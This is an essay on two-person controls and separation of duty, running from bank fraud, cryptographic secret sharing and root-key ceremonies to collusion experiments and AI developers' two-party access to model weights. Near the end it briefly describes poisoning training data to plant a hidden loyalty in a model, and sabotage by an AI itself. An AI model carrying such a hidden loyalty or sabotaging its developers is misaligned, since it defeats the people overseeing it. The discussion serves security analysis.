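An anonymous channel would have met a need at WorldCom, where Beresford and colleagues learned of only two employees who had complained to the human resources department about unethical accounting. The company acted on neither complaint, and both employees soon left. But complaints made through the channel go to the audit committee, which at WorldCom met for as little as three to five hours a year. The act also leaves the chief executive in charge of most of the people who approve transactions. Most of these requirements did not apply to FTX because it had no publicly traded shares.

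### What auditors and examiners can stop

A public company needs an outside auditor to approve its annual accounts, and the auditor can refuse. The auditor therefore comes close to being an outside approver for the accounts as a whole. But the auditor does not approve individual payments, and normally sees them after they have been made.

The auditor also depends on the company for information. WorldCom's staff repeatedly refused to let its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, into the computerized ledger where the internal auditors later found the fraud. They also refused requests for documents and interviews, and altered revenue reports before handing them over. Andersen did not tell the audit committee about this lack of cooperation, or that it privately rated WorldCom a "maximum risk" client. In 2000 WorldCom employees in Britain told Andersen's local staff that American managers had ordered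 them to release $33.6 million from reserves that were already too low. Andersen's American team apparently accepted senior management's explanation.

Outside auditors were the first to detect only about 2% of the frauds in the ACFE survey. Tips exposed 43%, and more than half of those tips came from employees. The comparison is somewhat unfair to auditors, because they look for errors large enough to distort the accounts, and the prospect of an audit may deter some frauds. But the survey suggests that a company's own staff usually know first, and that protecting them may matter more than adding another inspection.

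Bank examiners are more independent, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss them. Their agencies can fine a bank, remove its executives and order it to change its procedures. An examiner can find that one employee both enters and approves payments, as Leeson in effect did, and insist that the bank separate the jobs.

Examiners do not approve payments either, and they visit only periodically. Under the FDIC module, they choose the procedures relevant to each bank, then read reports, interview staff and watch employees at work. This is a good way to find a missing approver, but it is much less likely to reveal that a chief executive ordered two clerks to approve a payment.

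## Splitting keys and approvals in computing, 1979 to 2024

A bank's payment software can block a transfer until a second employee approves it, but system administrators, who install programs and control accounts, can often create a second login for themselves or switch off the check. They can also lock everyone else out. In 2008 Terry Childs was the only person with the passwords to San Francisco's city network. He refused to give them up even after his arrest, but eventually handed them to the mayor, as Pedersen recounts.

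### A secret on a straight line

San Francisco could have used the method Shamir published in 1979 to split a master password among three officials so that any two could recover it. No official could then have used the password alone or withheld it from the other two.

Ordinary locks can do the same job, but the number needed grows very quickly. Shamir cites a textbook puzzle about a cabinet that must open only when at least six of eleven scientists are present. It takes 462 locks, and each scientist carries 252 keys, because for every group of five there must be a lock that none of them can open but each of the other six can.

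Shamir's method replaces the locks with points on a line or curve. A 2-of-3 scheme needs only a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7 and arithmetic wraps round at the prime number 11, so 12 becomes 1 and 17 becomes 6.

1. A dealer picks a slope at random from 0 to 10, say 5. The line is y = 7 + 5x, and the secret is its height at x = 0.
2. The dealer gives each official one point on the line. Ana gets the height at x = 1, which is 12, or 1 after wrapping. Ben gets the height at x = 2, which is 17, or 6. Carla gets the height at x = 3, which is 22, or 0.
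3. The dealer destroys the secret and the slope.

Ana and Ben can recover the secret together. The line rises from 1 to 6 between their points, so the slope is 5. One step back from Ana's point, the height is 1 − 5 = −4, which wraps round to 7.

Ana learns nothing about the secret from her share alone. A secret of 0 with a slope of 1 would produce that share, and so would a secret of 2 with a slope of 10. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits her share with exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any slope. A faster computer would not help her, because her share doesn't contain the answer. The wrapping is necessary, because with ordinary numbers and a positive slope, she could infer from a share of 12 that the secret was below 12.

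Real systems use much larger primes. A threshold of three uses a parabola instead of a line, because it takes three points to determine a parabola, and higher thresholds use curves of higher degree.

Secret sharing protects a secret while it is split, but the whole secret exists when the dealer creates it and again when the holders combine their shares. In Shamir's cheque-signing example, a device assembles a temporary copy of the company's key and then destroys it. A manager who controls the dealer or the device could keep a copy and sign without the other share-holders. Cryptographers have since found ways for the holders to jointly create a key and sign with it without ever assembling it, which removes this weakness.

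### Clark and Wilson's separation of duty

Shamir's scheme controls who can use a secret, but most business fraud involves people changing records they are allowed to change. In 1987, David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, an accountant, proposed a model for that problem in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that military computer security was mostly about keeping secrets, while businesses cared more about keeping their records correct.

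In Clark and Wilson's model, users can change important data only through approved programs, and the system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data. This list can enforce segregation of duties, which Clark and Wilson called separation of duty. For example, it can stop the employee who orders goods from also recording their delivery.

The model also covers the people who write the list. Anyone who can certify a program or change its permissions may not run it. The FDIC's wire-transfer controls similarly separate the administrator who assigns approval rights from the employees who use them. Clark and Wilson acknowledged that employees could still collude, and suggested assigning people to tasks at random so that conspirators could not count on working together.

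### Making the same change twice

Even when software separates duties, administrators may be able to replace that software. *Two-Person Control Administration*, a 2009 paper by Potter, Bellovin and Nieh, describes ISE-T ("I See Everything Twice"), a system that keeps any single administrator from changing the real machine.

ISE-T gives two administrators separate copies of the machine. Each does the task on their own copy, and the software compares the resulting files. If the changes match, ISE-T applies them to the real machine. If not, it shows both administrators the differences. This is more demanding than ordinary approval because the second administrator has to do the task, not just glance at a request and approve it.

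Potter and colleagues tested the comparison with nine experienced computer users, who each carried out 11 tasks. The software could match the results of eight of the ten routine tasks, except in a few cases where users took different approaches. It failed on the other two because of fairly harmless differences. Installing a remote-login service creates a random encryption key, so no two copies were identical. When users edited a settings file, only some added a comment.

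For the last task, Potter and colleagues asked each user to plant a back door, a hidden way to regain full control of the machine. They didn't say where or how. No two users made the same back door, so ISE-T would have blocked every one.

This is good evidence that ISE-T can stop a lone saboteur, but the users had no reason to coordinate. Two administrators who agreed on a file name and location could make identical back doors, and ISE-T would install them. Pedersen also notes that the system would not stop administrators who collude. It also would not stop their manager, who could send both of them the same written instructions.

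Potter and colleagues accept that many businesses could not afford to do everything twice. The rule also causes trouble when only one administrator is available. For urgent work, they suggest letting that person act alone, recording every change, and having the second administrator check the record later, although a back door installed this way could already be in use by then.

### The NSA after Snowden

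Edward Snowden administered systems for the US National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii as a contractor. He took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013, according to a Defense Department inspector general's report in the National Security Archive. In June 2013 newspapers began to publish stories based on the documents, revealing that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk.

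On 18 June the agency's director, General Keith Alexander, told the House Select Intelligence Committee that the NSA was working on a two-person rule for system administrators. It had about 1,000 of them with similar access, most of them contractors, as The Washington Times (2013) reported. A month later Alexander gave more details. The rule covered:

- **Information:** an administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present, according to CBS News' *Officials say new anti-leak measures set at NSA*.
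- **Server rooms:** the agency locked them and required a team of two to enter.
- **Removable media:** only a few administrators could copy data to devices such as memory sticks, and they too came under the two-person rule, according to Hurriyet Daily News' *US overhauling intelligence access to try to prevent another mega-leak*.

The agency had some 15,000 sites to convert, and Alexander admitted that some small ones had only one administrator. Ashton Carter, the deputy secretary of defense, compared the new controls to those for nuclear weapons, because "there's always some aberrant individual somewhere" (U.S. Department of Defense, *Remarks by Deputy Secretary of Defense Carter at the Aspen Security Forum*, 2013). In *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* (2013), the security specialist Bruce Schneier called the rule "effective, if expensive" and recalled that the Navy had adopted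 something similar for encryption keys after a warrant officer, John Walker, sold keys to the Soviet Union.

Three years later the inspector general found that the NSA had only partly implemented two-person access to its data centres. At three of the four sites they visited, inspectors saw unlocked server racks or other unsecured equipment, so people who had properly entered a room could reach machines they were not authorized to use. The agency had introduced tiers of access for administrators and, according to FCW's *Watchdog* (2017), cut their number. But the inspectors found that it had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access and that its efforts had not fully met the aim of reducing the insider threat.

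Even a perfect two-person rule would have applied only to how staff handled information. An administrator would have needed a colleague to copy the phone records, but the director could collect them without an administrator's consent. Techdirt's *NSA's Response To Snowden Leaks Isn't To Stop Spying* (2013) criticized the agency for making leaks harder instead of collecting less data.

The NSA's leaders faced other checks. Officials told the House committee that 22 NSA employees could approve a phone number for searching, and that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviewed the programme every 90 days. The court was an outside approver because its judges, unlike the employees, did not work for the NSA's director. It heard only the government's side and rarely turned down an application, though officials said it often sent applications back with questions.

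In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorize the bulk collection of phone records, and Congress ended the collection that year. The lawsuit began within days of Snowden's first disclosures, and a two-person rule that had stopped him would probably have delayed or prevented it. Such a rule can still be justified, since a lone administrator is a poor judge of which secrets a country can safely reveal, and officials said the leaks did serious damage. But if outsiders depend on leaks to learn what an agency's leaders are doing, a rule that makes leaks harder can also make those leaders harder to check.

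### Code review and signed builds

Most programmers encounter the two-person rule as code review. A programmer proposes a change, a colleague reads it, and the software that stores the code blocks the merge until the colleague approves. Careful teams set the software to cancel the approval if the programmer then edits the change, and to require a reviewer who knows that part of the program.

Review covers the source code that people write, but computers run a program built from it. An engineer who can build the program on a laptop and install it can have harmless code reviewed and then install something else. Companies prevent this with signed builds. A separate service builds the program from the reviewed code and attaches a digital signature, and the company's machines run only programs that carry it.

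A digital signature on a software package can show who made it, but it doesn't show that anyone else checked it. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years winning the trust of the tool's maintainer and had gained the power to publish releases. The code that activated the back door was in the release packages but not in the public source code. The packages had genuine signatures because Jia Tan had signed them.

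Companies also need a way to repair a failing service without waiting for a reviewer, which engineers call "break-glass" access. Some let whoever is on call use it, while others require a senior engineer or the security team to agree. The system should then alert other people and record what happened so that someone can review the change the next day.

The people who grant these exceptions usually work for the same leaders as everyone else, and repository administrators may not need an exception. On GitHub, a widely used site for storing code, administrators can bypass a required review by default. A setting can apply the requirement to them too, but an administrator can turn it off. A chief executive who can instruct the administrators can therefore get an unreviewed change into the product, though probably not without leaving a record.

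### The internet's root key

The root key, one of the most important keys on the internet, requires people from outside the organization that operates it. When someone types a web address, the domain name system finds the right computer. The search starts from the root zone, a list of top-level domains such as .com and .uk. Digital signatures let software check that nobody has altered the answers, and the chain of signatures begins with the root key.

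Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) operates this key under an agreement with its parent organization, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS April 2025* (2025). IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, is the traditional name for the work PTI does. The key stays inside tamper-resistant hardware at two sites, one in Virginia and one in California.

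About four times a year, staff and volunteers meet at one of the sites for a signing ceremony. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides the work among a ceremony administrator, controllers for the safes, several witnesses and the volunteers, called cryptographic officers. The staff open the safes. Each officer brings a key that opens a deposit box holding credentials for the hardware, as *Trusted Community Representative Roles* explains. Each site has seven officers, and three of them must provide credentials before the hardware can sign the keys that will protect the root zone for the next quarter. The officers also tell the wider internet community whether the ceremony went properly.

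Seven other volunteers hold recovery shares. If PTI lost every working copy of the key, five of them together could unlock an encrypted backup. According to Pedersen, there were 21 volunteers in 2010, with 13 reserves, and they came from all over the world.

| Action | Volunteers who must refuse to block it |
|---|---|
| A normal signing at one site | 5 of that site's 7 officers |
| Normal signings at both sites | 10 of the 14 officers, 5 at each site |
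| Recovering a lost key from the backup | 3 of the 7 share-holders |
| Adding or removing a top-level domain | Their refusal has no effect |
| Changing the ceremony rules or replacing a volunteer | Their refusal has no effect |

The first two rows show a real check on the whole organization. Even if every PTI employee conspired, they could not use the normal procedure to sign a false key that would let them forge the root zone. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) allows staff who break its rules to be dismissed, but the officers don't work for PTI. The officers can't misuse the key by themselves either, because the hardware is in PTI's safes.

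But the deposit boxes are in PTI's safes too, and a locksmith can drill a box. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) covers cases in which the officers are unavailable. In April 2020, when the pandemic stopped most travel, officers willingly sent their keys to the staff and watched the ceremony by video. This was a sensible way to keep the system working, but it also showed that staff can run a ceremony without an officer in the room. As with the Illinois safe deposit company, the volunteer officers can stop the operator from getting in quietly by the ordinary method, but the operator may still be able to get in another way.

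A refusal would also take time to have an effect, because each ceremony prepares signatures in advance. For example, PTI scheduled the ceremony covering the last quarter of 2026 for 12 August, according to *DNSSEC Information*. The domain name system can work without the signatures, so Pedersen overstates the risk in writing that disabling them would essentially shut down web browsing worldwide. But if the signatures expired while software still expected them, services that check signatures would reject the root's answers until their operators turned off the checking.

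The officers have no say over the contents of the root zone. They help sign a set of keys, which a separate company, Verisign, uses to sign the zone. ICANN would not need their consent to add a domain, even if all 14 officers thought it disastrous. They could retaliate by refusing to sign the next set of keys, but that would endanger every domain in the zone.

ICANN also chose the first volunteers from the applicants, and ICANN and PTI still fill vacancies. The volunteers are more independent than employees, but they don't fully qualify as outside approvers. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a 2008 proposal on a US government website, would have gone further by dividing the root key among several organizations. ICANN could not then have replaced another organization's share-holder, although someone would still have had to choose the organizations. If a key needs three shares, Shamir's mathematics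 guarantees that two are useless, but it doesn't ensure that the holders are independent of one another or of the chief executive.

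## Tests of whether a second person helps, 2009 to 2026

Most advice on two-person rules is based on the assumption that two people are less likely than one to do something wrong. Transparency International and the OECD recommend such rules against corruption under the name "four-eyes principle", but Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, found no traceable evidence that the principle works. Economists and psychologists have since tested pairs, mostly of students, in games played for small sums of money. Meanwhile, airline regulators and advisers on biological laboratories had little evidence either way when they decided whether to require a second person.

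### Two officials and one bribe

Schikora ran a bribery game with 192 participants at the University of Munich. Some played bribers and others officials, though the instructions used neutral words. Each round had up to three steps:

1. The briber has 12 units of money and offers the official any part of it. The experimenter triples the offer, on the theory that money is worth more to a poor official than to a rich briber.
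2. The official accepts or rejects the offer. An official who rejects it keeps only the original amount, and the rest goes to the public.
3. An official who accepts decides whether to return the favour. Returning it costs the official 4 units and the public 24, and earns the briber 16. Otherwise the public loses only 4.

In some sessions "the public" was other participants, and in others it was a donation to Doctors Without Borders. Everyone played ten rounds with the same partners.

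In half of the sessions, two officials decided together. They first voted separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's votes and voted again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange text messages for a minute. After that, the honest choice stood unless both officials wanted the corrupt one.

With one official, 25% of possible deals ended in a returned favour. With two, the figure was 47% when each official received a full bribe and 42% when they split one. If two officials had each independently gone along 25% of the time, only about 6% of deals would have succeeded.

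The officials had vetoes but often gave them up. When each received a full bribe, they disagreed at first in 32% of deals, and 73% of those disagreements ended in a corrupt deal. When they split the bribe, the figures were 39% and 53%.

Simple algebra gives the point at which giving way makes a pair worse than one person. Suppose a share p of officials would take a bribe if left to themselves, and an unwilling official gives way to a willing partner with probability c. In pairs formed at random, both are willing p² of the time and exactly one is willing 2p(1 − p) of the time. The pair therefore takes the bribe with probability

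p² + 2p(1 − p)c.

This is greater than p whenever c is more than one half, whatever the value of p. In both versions of Schikora's game, objectors gave way more than half the time.

The messages help explain why. Schikora sorted 132 statements from the 22 pairs who wrote to each other. More than half were about how to earn more in later rounds, for example by returning a favour to keep the briber paying or withholding it to get a bigger bribe next time. Only 12% mentioned the harm to others. When someone raised it, a message about profit usually followed, and 82% of those exchanges ended in a corrupt deal. Pairs were also shrewder than lone officials. They were much more likely to reward large bribes and, if anything, less likely to reward small ones.

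This evidence comes from only 28 pairs of officials, in a game where nobody could be caught. The result also seems to depend on whether the second person is on the official's side or the briber's. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the pair on the briber's side. They found no effect in a single round, but fewer bribes when the game was repeated. In Munich, repetition helped the corrupt officials build a profitable relationship, so it can evidently help or hinder corruption.

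### Pairs who report dice rolls

In another game, two players can make money just by lying, without a briber. For *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) recruited 280 students in Germany to play it in pairs. The first player rolled a die in private and reported a number. The second player saw the report, rolled another die in private, and reported a number too. In the main version, if the reports matched, each player received that number of euros, so two reported sixes earned them €6 each. If the reports didn't match, neither player received anything.

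Honest players would match one time in six. Over 20 rounds, the pairs in the main version reported matches 81.5% of the time. Another 36 students played both roles alone.

| Who played, and how they were paid | Rounds with a reported match |
|---|---|
| Honest players (expected by chance) | 16.7% |
| A pair, with the second player paid €1 whatever happened | 41.5% |
| One person playing both roles | 54.9% |
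| A pair, with the second player paid €1 for any match | 61% |
| A pair, with both paid the value of the match | 81.5% |

The second player is a little like an approver, because the first earns nothing unless the second reports a match. Paying the second player a flat fee cut reported matches by about half, which is a good argument for paying approvers the same whether they approve or refuse. But second players on a flat fee still reported more than twice as many matches as chance would produce, so some were still lying even though only their partners gained.

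Players also took cues from each other. In the main version, five first players reported a six in all 20 rounds, and all five partners reported a match every time. In the other 15 pairs, only five second players always reported a match. Weisel and Shalvi got similar results when they repeated the main and flat-fee versions in Britain.

The second player could not see the first player's die, so the game tests whether people will join in a lie when neither can prove that the other lied, not whether a second person would notice wrongdoing.

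### Sharing the blame

A partner can change what a person is willing to do even if the two never communicate. Behnk, Hao and Reuben (2017) tested this with 197 students in Spain for *Partners in Crime*, a study published by the IZA Institute of Labor Economics. A sender chose which of two messages to send to a receiver, who nearly always followed it. One message led to €10 for everyone, while the other left the receiver with €3 and paid the sender up to €17. In some groups, two senders had to consent to the harmful message and could not talk to each other.

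Behnk and colleagues measured the smallest extra payment for which each sender would choose the harmful message. Senders with a partner wanted €1.40 less, on average, than those who decided alone. They also rated the message as more acceptable, and those who sent it reported less guilt (2.7 on a seven-point scale, against 4.2 for lone senders). In another test with 66 people, a partner who shared in the proceeds but had no say in the decision did not have this effect. People apparently felt less responsible only when someone else had decided with them, as an approver does.

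Even so, pairs who both had to agree delivered 11 of 38 harmful messages (29%), while lone senders delivered 17 of 39 (44%). The comparison is rough because the pairs divided the gain in a way that often left one sender with little reason to consent. But it suggests that a veto can still work when each person has become more willing to do harm, as long as nobody can persuade the objector to agree.

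### How solid the laboratory findings are

The largest review, *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), combines 34 manuscripts with 10,923 participants, who made 87,771 decisions in 21 tasks. Groups lied more when the stakes were higher and when their lies did not hurt a third party. People lied more when their partners did, and lying increased as a task went on.

Groups also lied less in field studies than in laboratories. Leib and colleagues suggest that laboratories may attract people who particularly want to earn money. In one of the few field studies, restaurant staff gave 97 pairs of diners too much change, and the researchers recorded whether the diners returned it.

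The review is less broad than its totals imply, because about 78% of the decisions come from Weisel and Shalvi's dice game. It covers only groups, so it can't measure how much worse a pair behaves than one person, and it leaves out experiments that punished lying. In a few tasks the second person can check what the first one did, which is closer to a real approval. In one of these, the first player can offer the checker a share of the money before the checker decides whether to approve a false report.

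Attempts to repeat the original dice experiment have given it some support. Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues (2017), in *The collaborative roots of corruption?*, stressed the importance of context, and an online atlas of replications records their result as mixed. Du, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty*, had pairs play face to face, which is closer to how colleagues work than an anonymous screen. Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, examined 286 results and found reason to doubt the evidence across the field. The finding that some pairs collude readily seems fairly safe, but the exact percentages seem unreliable.

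### Two people in the cockpit

On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a Germanwings co-pilot, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountainside in France, killing all 150 people on board. Within days the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, recommended that at least two crew members, including one qualified pilot, stay in the cockpit throughout a flight. On most aircraft this meant a flight attendant came in when a pilot went to the lavatory. In July 2015 a task force advised keeping the recommendation and evaluating it after a year.

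The evaluation was an opinion survey. EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) reports about 3,800 responses from people and organizations, 86% of them from individual pilots. To keep those pilots from dominating the results, the agency also analysed a smaller set of 268 responses, which included every airline, regulator and trade association that answered but only 50 individual pilots. In the smaller set, 165 respondents thought the measures were not effective and appropriate, and 81 thought they were.

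The most common objection was that the rule made flights less secure. Germany's airline association argued that opening the cockpit door more often gave intruders more chances to enter, the trade site Airline Suppliers reported. Respondents also worried about distraction, extra work and stress for cabin crew, and the lack of clear instructions for the flight attendant in the cockpit. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, complained in *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016) that the rule was not based on a thorough threat assessment and that such a crash was extremely rare. Many respondents preferred better medical and psychological checks, different door-lock procedures, or a lavatory inside the cockpit.

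In July 2016 EASA let each airline decide whether to require two people in the cockpit, subject to a risk assessment. RTÉ (2016) reported that EASA had softened its recommendation after talks with the industry. German airlines dropped the rule the following spring. Their association said an evaluation had found that the rule "does not increase security", according to DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule*.

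On 18 May 2026 EASA reversed its position again. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) recommends two authorized people in the cockpit during flight, though a national regulator may accept another arrangement if the airline shows that the alternative is equally safe. The main reason this time was illness. In 2024 a Lufthansa co-pilot lost consciousness while the captain was out of the cockpit. EASA also cited experience in the United States, China and Japan, where the rule is compulsory, and at European airlines that had adopted it voluntarily. It concluded that the rule had created no greater risk than that of a pilot being locked out of the cockpit, but it published no accident rates to support this.

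A second person in the cockpit is much better suited to helping when a pilot falls unconscious than to stopping one who intends murder. An unconscious pilot doesn't hide anything or resist, and the second person mainly has to open the door and raise the alarm. EASA therefore accepts a flight attendant with more than a year's experience and some training, but wants anyone who isn't a qualified pilot kept out of the pilots' seats. A flight attendant might also deter a pilot like Lubitz, or let the captain back in, but might not recognize a dangerous change to the controls in time.

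Pilots care about that difference in competence. In 2025, when the industry was considering flights with one pilot at the controls during the cruise, the president of the European Cockpit Association insisted on "two well-rested, qualified, and trained pilots" at all times, according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. Pilots' jobs are at stake, but the argument is consistent with their earlier one. A second pilot can catch errors that a flight attendant cannot. Similarly, nuclear weapons crews must understand the task they are watching.

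### Laboratories that handle dangerous germs

Watching a biologist at work is a harder version of the same problem. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist, had sent them, and part of its case was that he had spent unusual hours alone in the laboratory at night before the mailings. Ivins died in 2008, before any trial. A rule against working alone was an obvious response.

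The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, declined to make a two-person rule compulsory in 2009 and 2011. In 2009 it also advised against a national programme for screening and monitoring laboratory staff. It saw too little evidence that this would catch malicious insiders to justify the burden on research.

The two-person rule also suits germs less well than warheads. A scientist can carry away a sample too small to see and grow more of it elsewhere, so an attentive partner could miss the theft and a count of the vials might not reveal it. The partner would need to understand the experiment, and a small laboratory may have nobody else who does. Having a partner in the room also exposes one more person to the germ, though the partner could help after an accident. Pedersen nonetheless lists biosecurity among the modern industries that use two-person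 control, so some laboratories use it even though no national rule requires it.

### From students to vetted staff

Results from the games suggest some easy ways to improve a two-person rule. An approver should not share in the gain from approving. It may also help if the two people record their decisions before discussing them, and if a first refusal stands until someone outside the pair has reviewed it. In Schikora's game, the officials also voted separately, but a refusal led only to another vote and a chat.

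The evidence for changing partners is more indirect. In a 2004 experiment by the economist Klaus Abbink, bribery fell when officials dealt with a different briber each round, though this changed the official's client rather than a colleague. Leib and colleagues found that partners' lies are correlated and increase over time, which is a reason not to keep the same two people together for years. They also cite research in which groups that included people who followed the rules were less prone to spreading dishonesty, so the choice of new partner matters.

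It is much less clear how often vetted staff would collude. The students risked nothing by cheating, and the harm was usually a small loss to an experimenter or a stranger. A guard who helps to steal a weapon risks prison, and a programmer who approves a back door may lose their career. In a real workplace, fear of being reported by a partner may also stop someone from proposing the crime, but most of the games remove this deterrent by design.

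In the formula above, vetting should reduce p, the share of people who would do wrong on their own, but it may do little to reduce c, the chance that an honest colleague gives way. With p at 1% and c at 10%, as in the earlier illustration of paired staff, a pair is much safer than one person. But if c is 73%, as in one version of the Munich game, the pair fails about 1.5% of the time, more often than one person would.

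Nobody appears to have measured c among weapons guards or programmers. The Munich figure is probably far too high for stealing a warhead, because few people could mistake that for a minor favour. It may be more accurate for everyday shortcuts. The missile officers who left a blast door open while one of them slept both benefited from the arrangement, and they had a long shift together with plenty of time to talk.

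The games also paired equals, and no player could order a partner to agree, dismiss one who refused, or find another. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied leaders who turn a blind eye when subordinates cheat, but not subordinates whom a leader tells to cheat. In Munich a refusal ended the deal for that round because the briber had nobody else to ask, whereas at WorldCom, when an employee refused to make a false entry, managers found someone else to make it.

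## AI developers adopt two-party approval, 2023 to 2026

AI developers copied their two-person rules from bank vaults, factories and large software companies. *Frontier Model Security* (2023), a statement from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, called for "two-party control" over every system used to develop, train, host and deploy the most advanced AI.

Under this design, nobody has standing access to critical systems. An employee who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason, and gets it for a limited time. Anthropic said that major technology companies already worked this way, to guard against skilled outside attackers and their own staff, and that even small AI companies could afford it. Anthropic itself was still introducing the controls. It suggested that governments could soon require the AI companies and cloud providers they buy from to use them.

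### Where one employee could do harm

A bank's second approver mostly looks at payments. An AI company's approvers have to judge several quite different actions.

| Action | What one employee could do alone | What a second person would have to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the model weights | Take the numbers that make up the model and run it elsewhere without safeguards | Who wants the weights and why, how much data will move, and where it will go |
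| Altering training data or reward signals | Teach the model a fault or a hidden preference | The data and its origin, the code that scores the model's answers, and the behaviour of the trained model |
| Changing the system prompt | Change what the model tells millions of users within minutes | Every instruction the model will receive, and its answers with and without the change |
| Releasing a model | Put out a model that is untested or lacks its safeguards | The test results, evidence that the tested model is the one going out, and the state of its safeguards |

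System prompts are the easiest of these to review because they are short and in plain language, so a colleague who reads one can usually tell what it is for.

Requests for the weights are harder to judge, because an honest engineer and a thief would ask for the same access and could give the same reason. The approver can check that the reason is plausible but won't see how the access is used, so the company also needs to limit what anyone with access can do.

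Before a release, the approver mainly needs to know that nobody has swapped the model since the tests. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic recommended ensuring this with existing software standards that create a chain of custody from the developer to the deployed model, much like the signed builds described earlier.

Training data is the hardest to review. A reviewer can read a change to the scoring code but not a training set of billions of words, and so has to rely on records of where the data came from and on tests of the finished model. Those tests find only behaviour that someone thought to look for, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to detect a secret loyalty (a hidden disposition to serve one person or group).

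### What Anthropic reported in 2025

In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding plan to end standing access to its weights through multi-party authorization and compulsory code review. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described the result. The company brought in this set of protections in May 2025 with a new model, Claude Opus 4. An employee who wants access to the weights now has to:

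1. log in with a physical security key;
2. give a justification;
3. get a second person's authorization at the time of the request.

The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic says this makes it less likely that a single compromised account will expose the weights. A criminal who steals an engineer's login still needs one of the engineer's colleagues to approve the request, and that colleague may ask the engineer about it.

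Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are large (several terabytes, according to an Anthropic risk report from February 2026), a low limit makes them slow to copy. Two terabytes, for example, would take about five and a half hours to copy at 100 megabytes a second, but 23 days at one megabyte a second. Like a bank's time lock, the limit still works when both the requester and the approver are dishonest. The limits were preliminary in 2025, and Anthropic expected it to take time to lower them enough to make an undetected theft very difficult.

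Anthropic required extra reviews of some code changes in the repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure, and named the teams responsible for critical parts. It used Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Companies that host its models had to have equivalent controls, including multi-party code review and approval for access to deployed models.

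These controls were among more than 100, but the ones Anthropic described focused on theft of the weights, whereas its 2023 statement had covered every system involved in development. The company also said it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses to our controls." New systems normally have exceptions, but each one may allow one person to act alone.

In 2026, a few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to its models and used them outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. One model was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable, which was available to them for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. An outside tip exposed the problem in April, and Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes. Requiring a second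 approver for access to the weights would not have prevented the misuse, because the contractors used the models without taking the weights.

### The insiders Anthropic left out

The 2025 protections were meant to stop most attackers, including criminal hackers, corporate spies and some insiders. Anthropic's policy divided insiders by their access. A "basic" insider has neither standing nor temporary access to systems that process the weights. A "sophisticated" insider has standing access or can request temporary access, regardless of technical skill.

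Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders but put sophisticated insiders out of scope. The excluded group includes people who can request access to the model weights, whom two-party control restrains most directly. Two-party control may well stop some of them, but Anthropic did not claim that its protections as a whole would do so.

Anthropic added this exclusion on 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change a minor revision to a footnote.

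The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons. The main danger at that level of capability was that a model would help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic thought this would require many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get it through a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic thought they added little to the risk. The other danger it considered was sabotage by the AI itself, which does not depend on theft.

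This argument is reasonable if the thief keeps the weights or sells them to one buyer. It is weaker if the thief posts them online, because one employee would then have given everyone an unguarded model.

By February 2026 Anthropic had changed its explanation for leaving sophisticated insiders out of scope. In 2025 it had explained that protection against them was unnecessary at that level of risk. In its February 2026 risk report, which still excluded them, it acknowledged that it could not yet provide that protection, writing that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". When it announced the protections in 2025, Anthropic had said that it would keep working on more sophisticated insider threats.

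### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

Claude runs in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all develop their own AI models. In November 2025 a critic argued that Anthropic was breaking its own policy, which promised protection against corporate espionage teams. If a senior executive at one of the three companies ordered such a team to take Claude's weights, the team could get physical access to the machines that run Claude, and the critic thought a competent team would then succeed.

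Anthropic staff answered that the company applied the same protections in every cloud and had made no exceptions. They also said the policy did not cover this threat, because people with authorized access at a cloud provider were also insiders, whom the May 2025 footnote had excluded.

The critic replied that hardly anyone would take "insiders" to include another company's executives. The reading also left a gap, because most people who could reach the machines had no authority to handle the weights. If only authorized people counted as sophisticated insiders, the rest would count as ordinary corporate spies, whom Anthropic had promised to stop. The footnote referred to access to *systems that process* the weights, which could cover far more people than access to the weights themselves. An Anthropic employee who took part said he had been thinking of authorized access to the weights and,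 even after asking around, was not sure why the footnote was worded differently.

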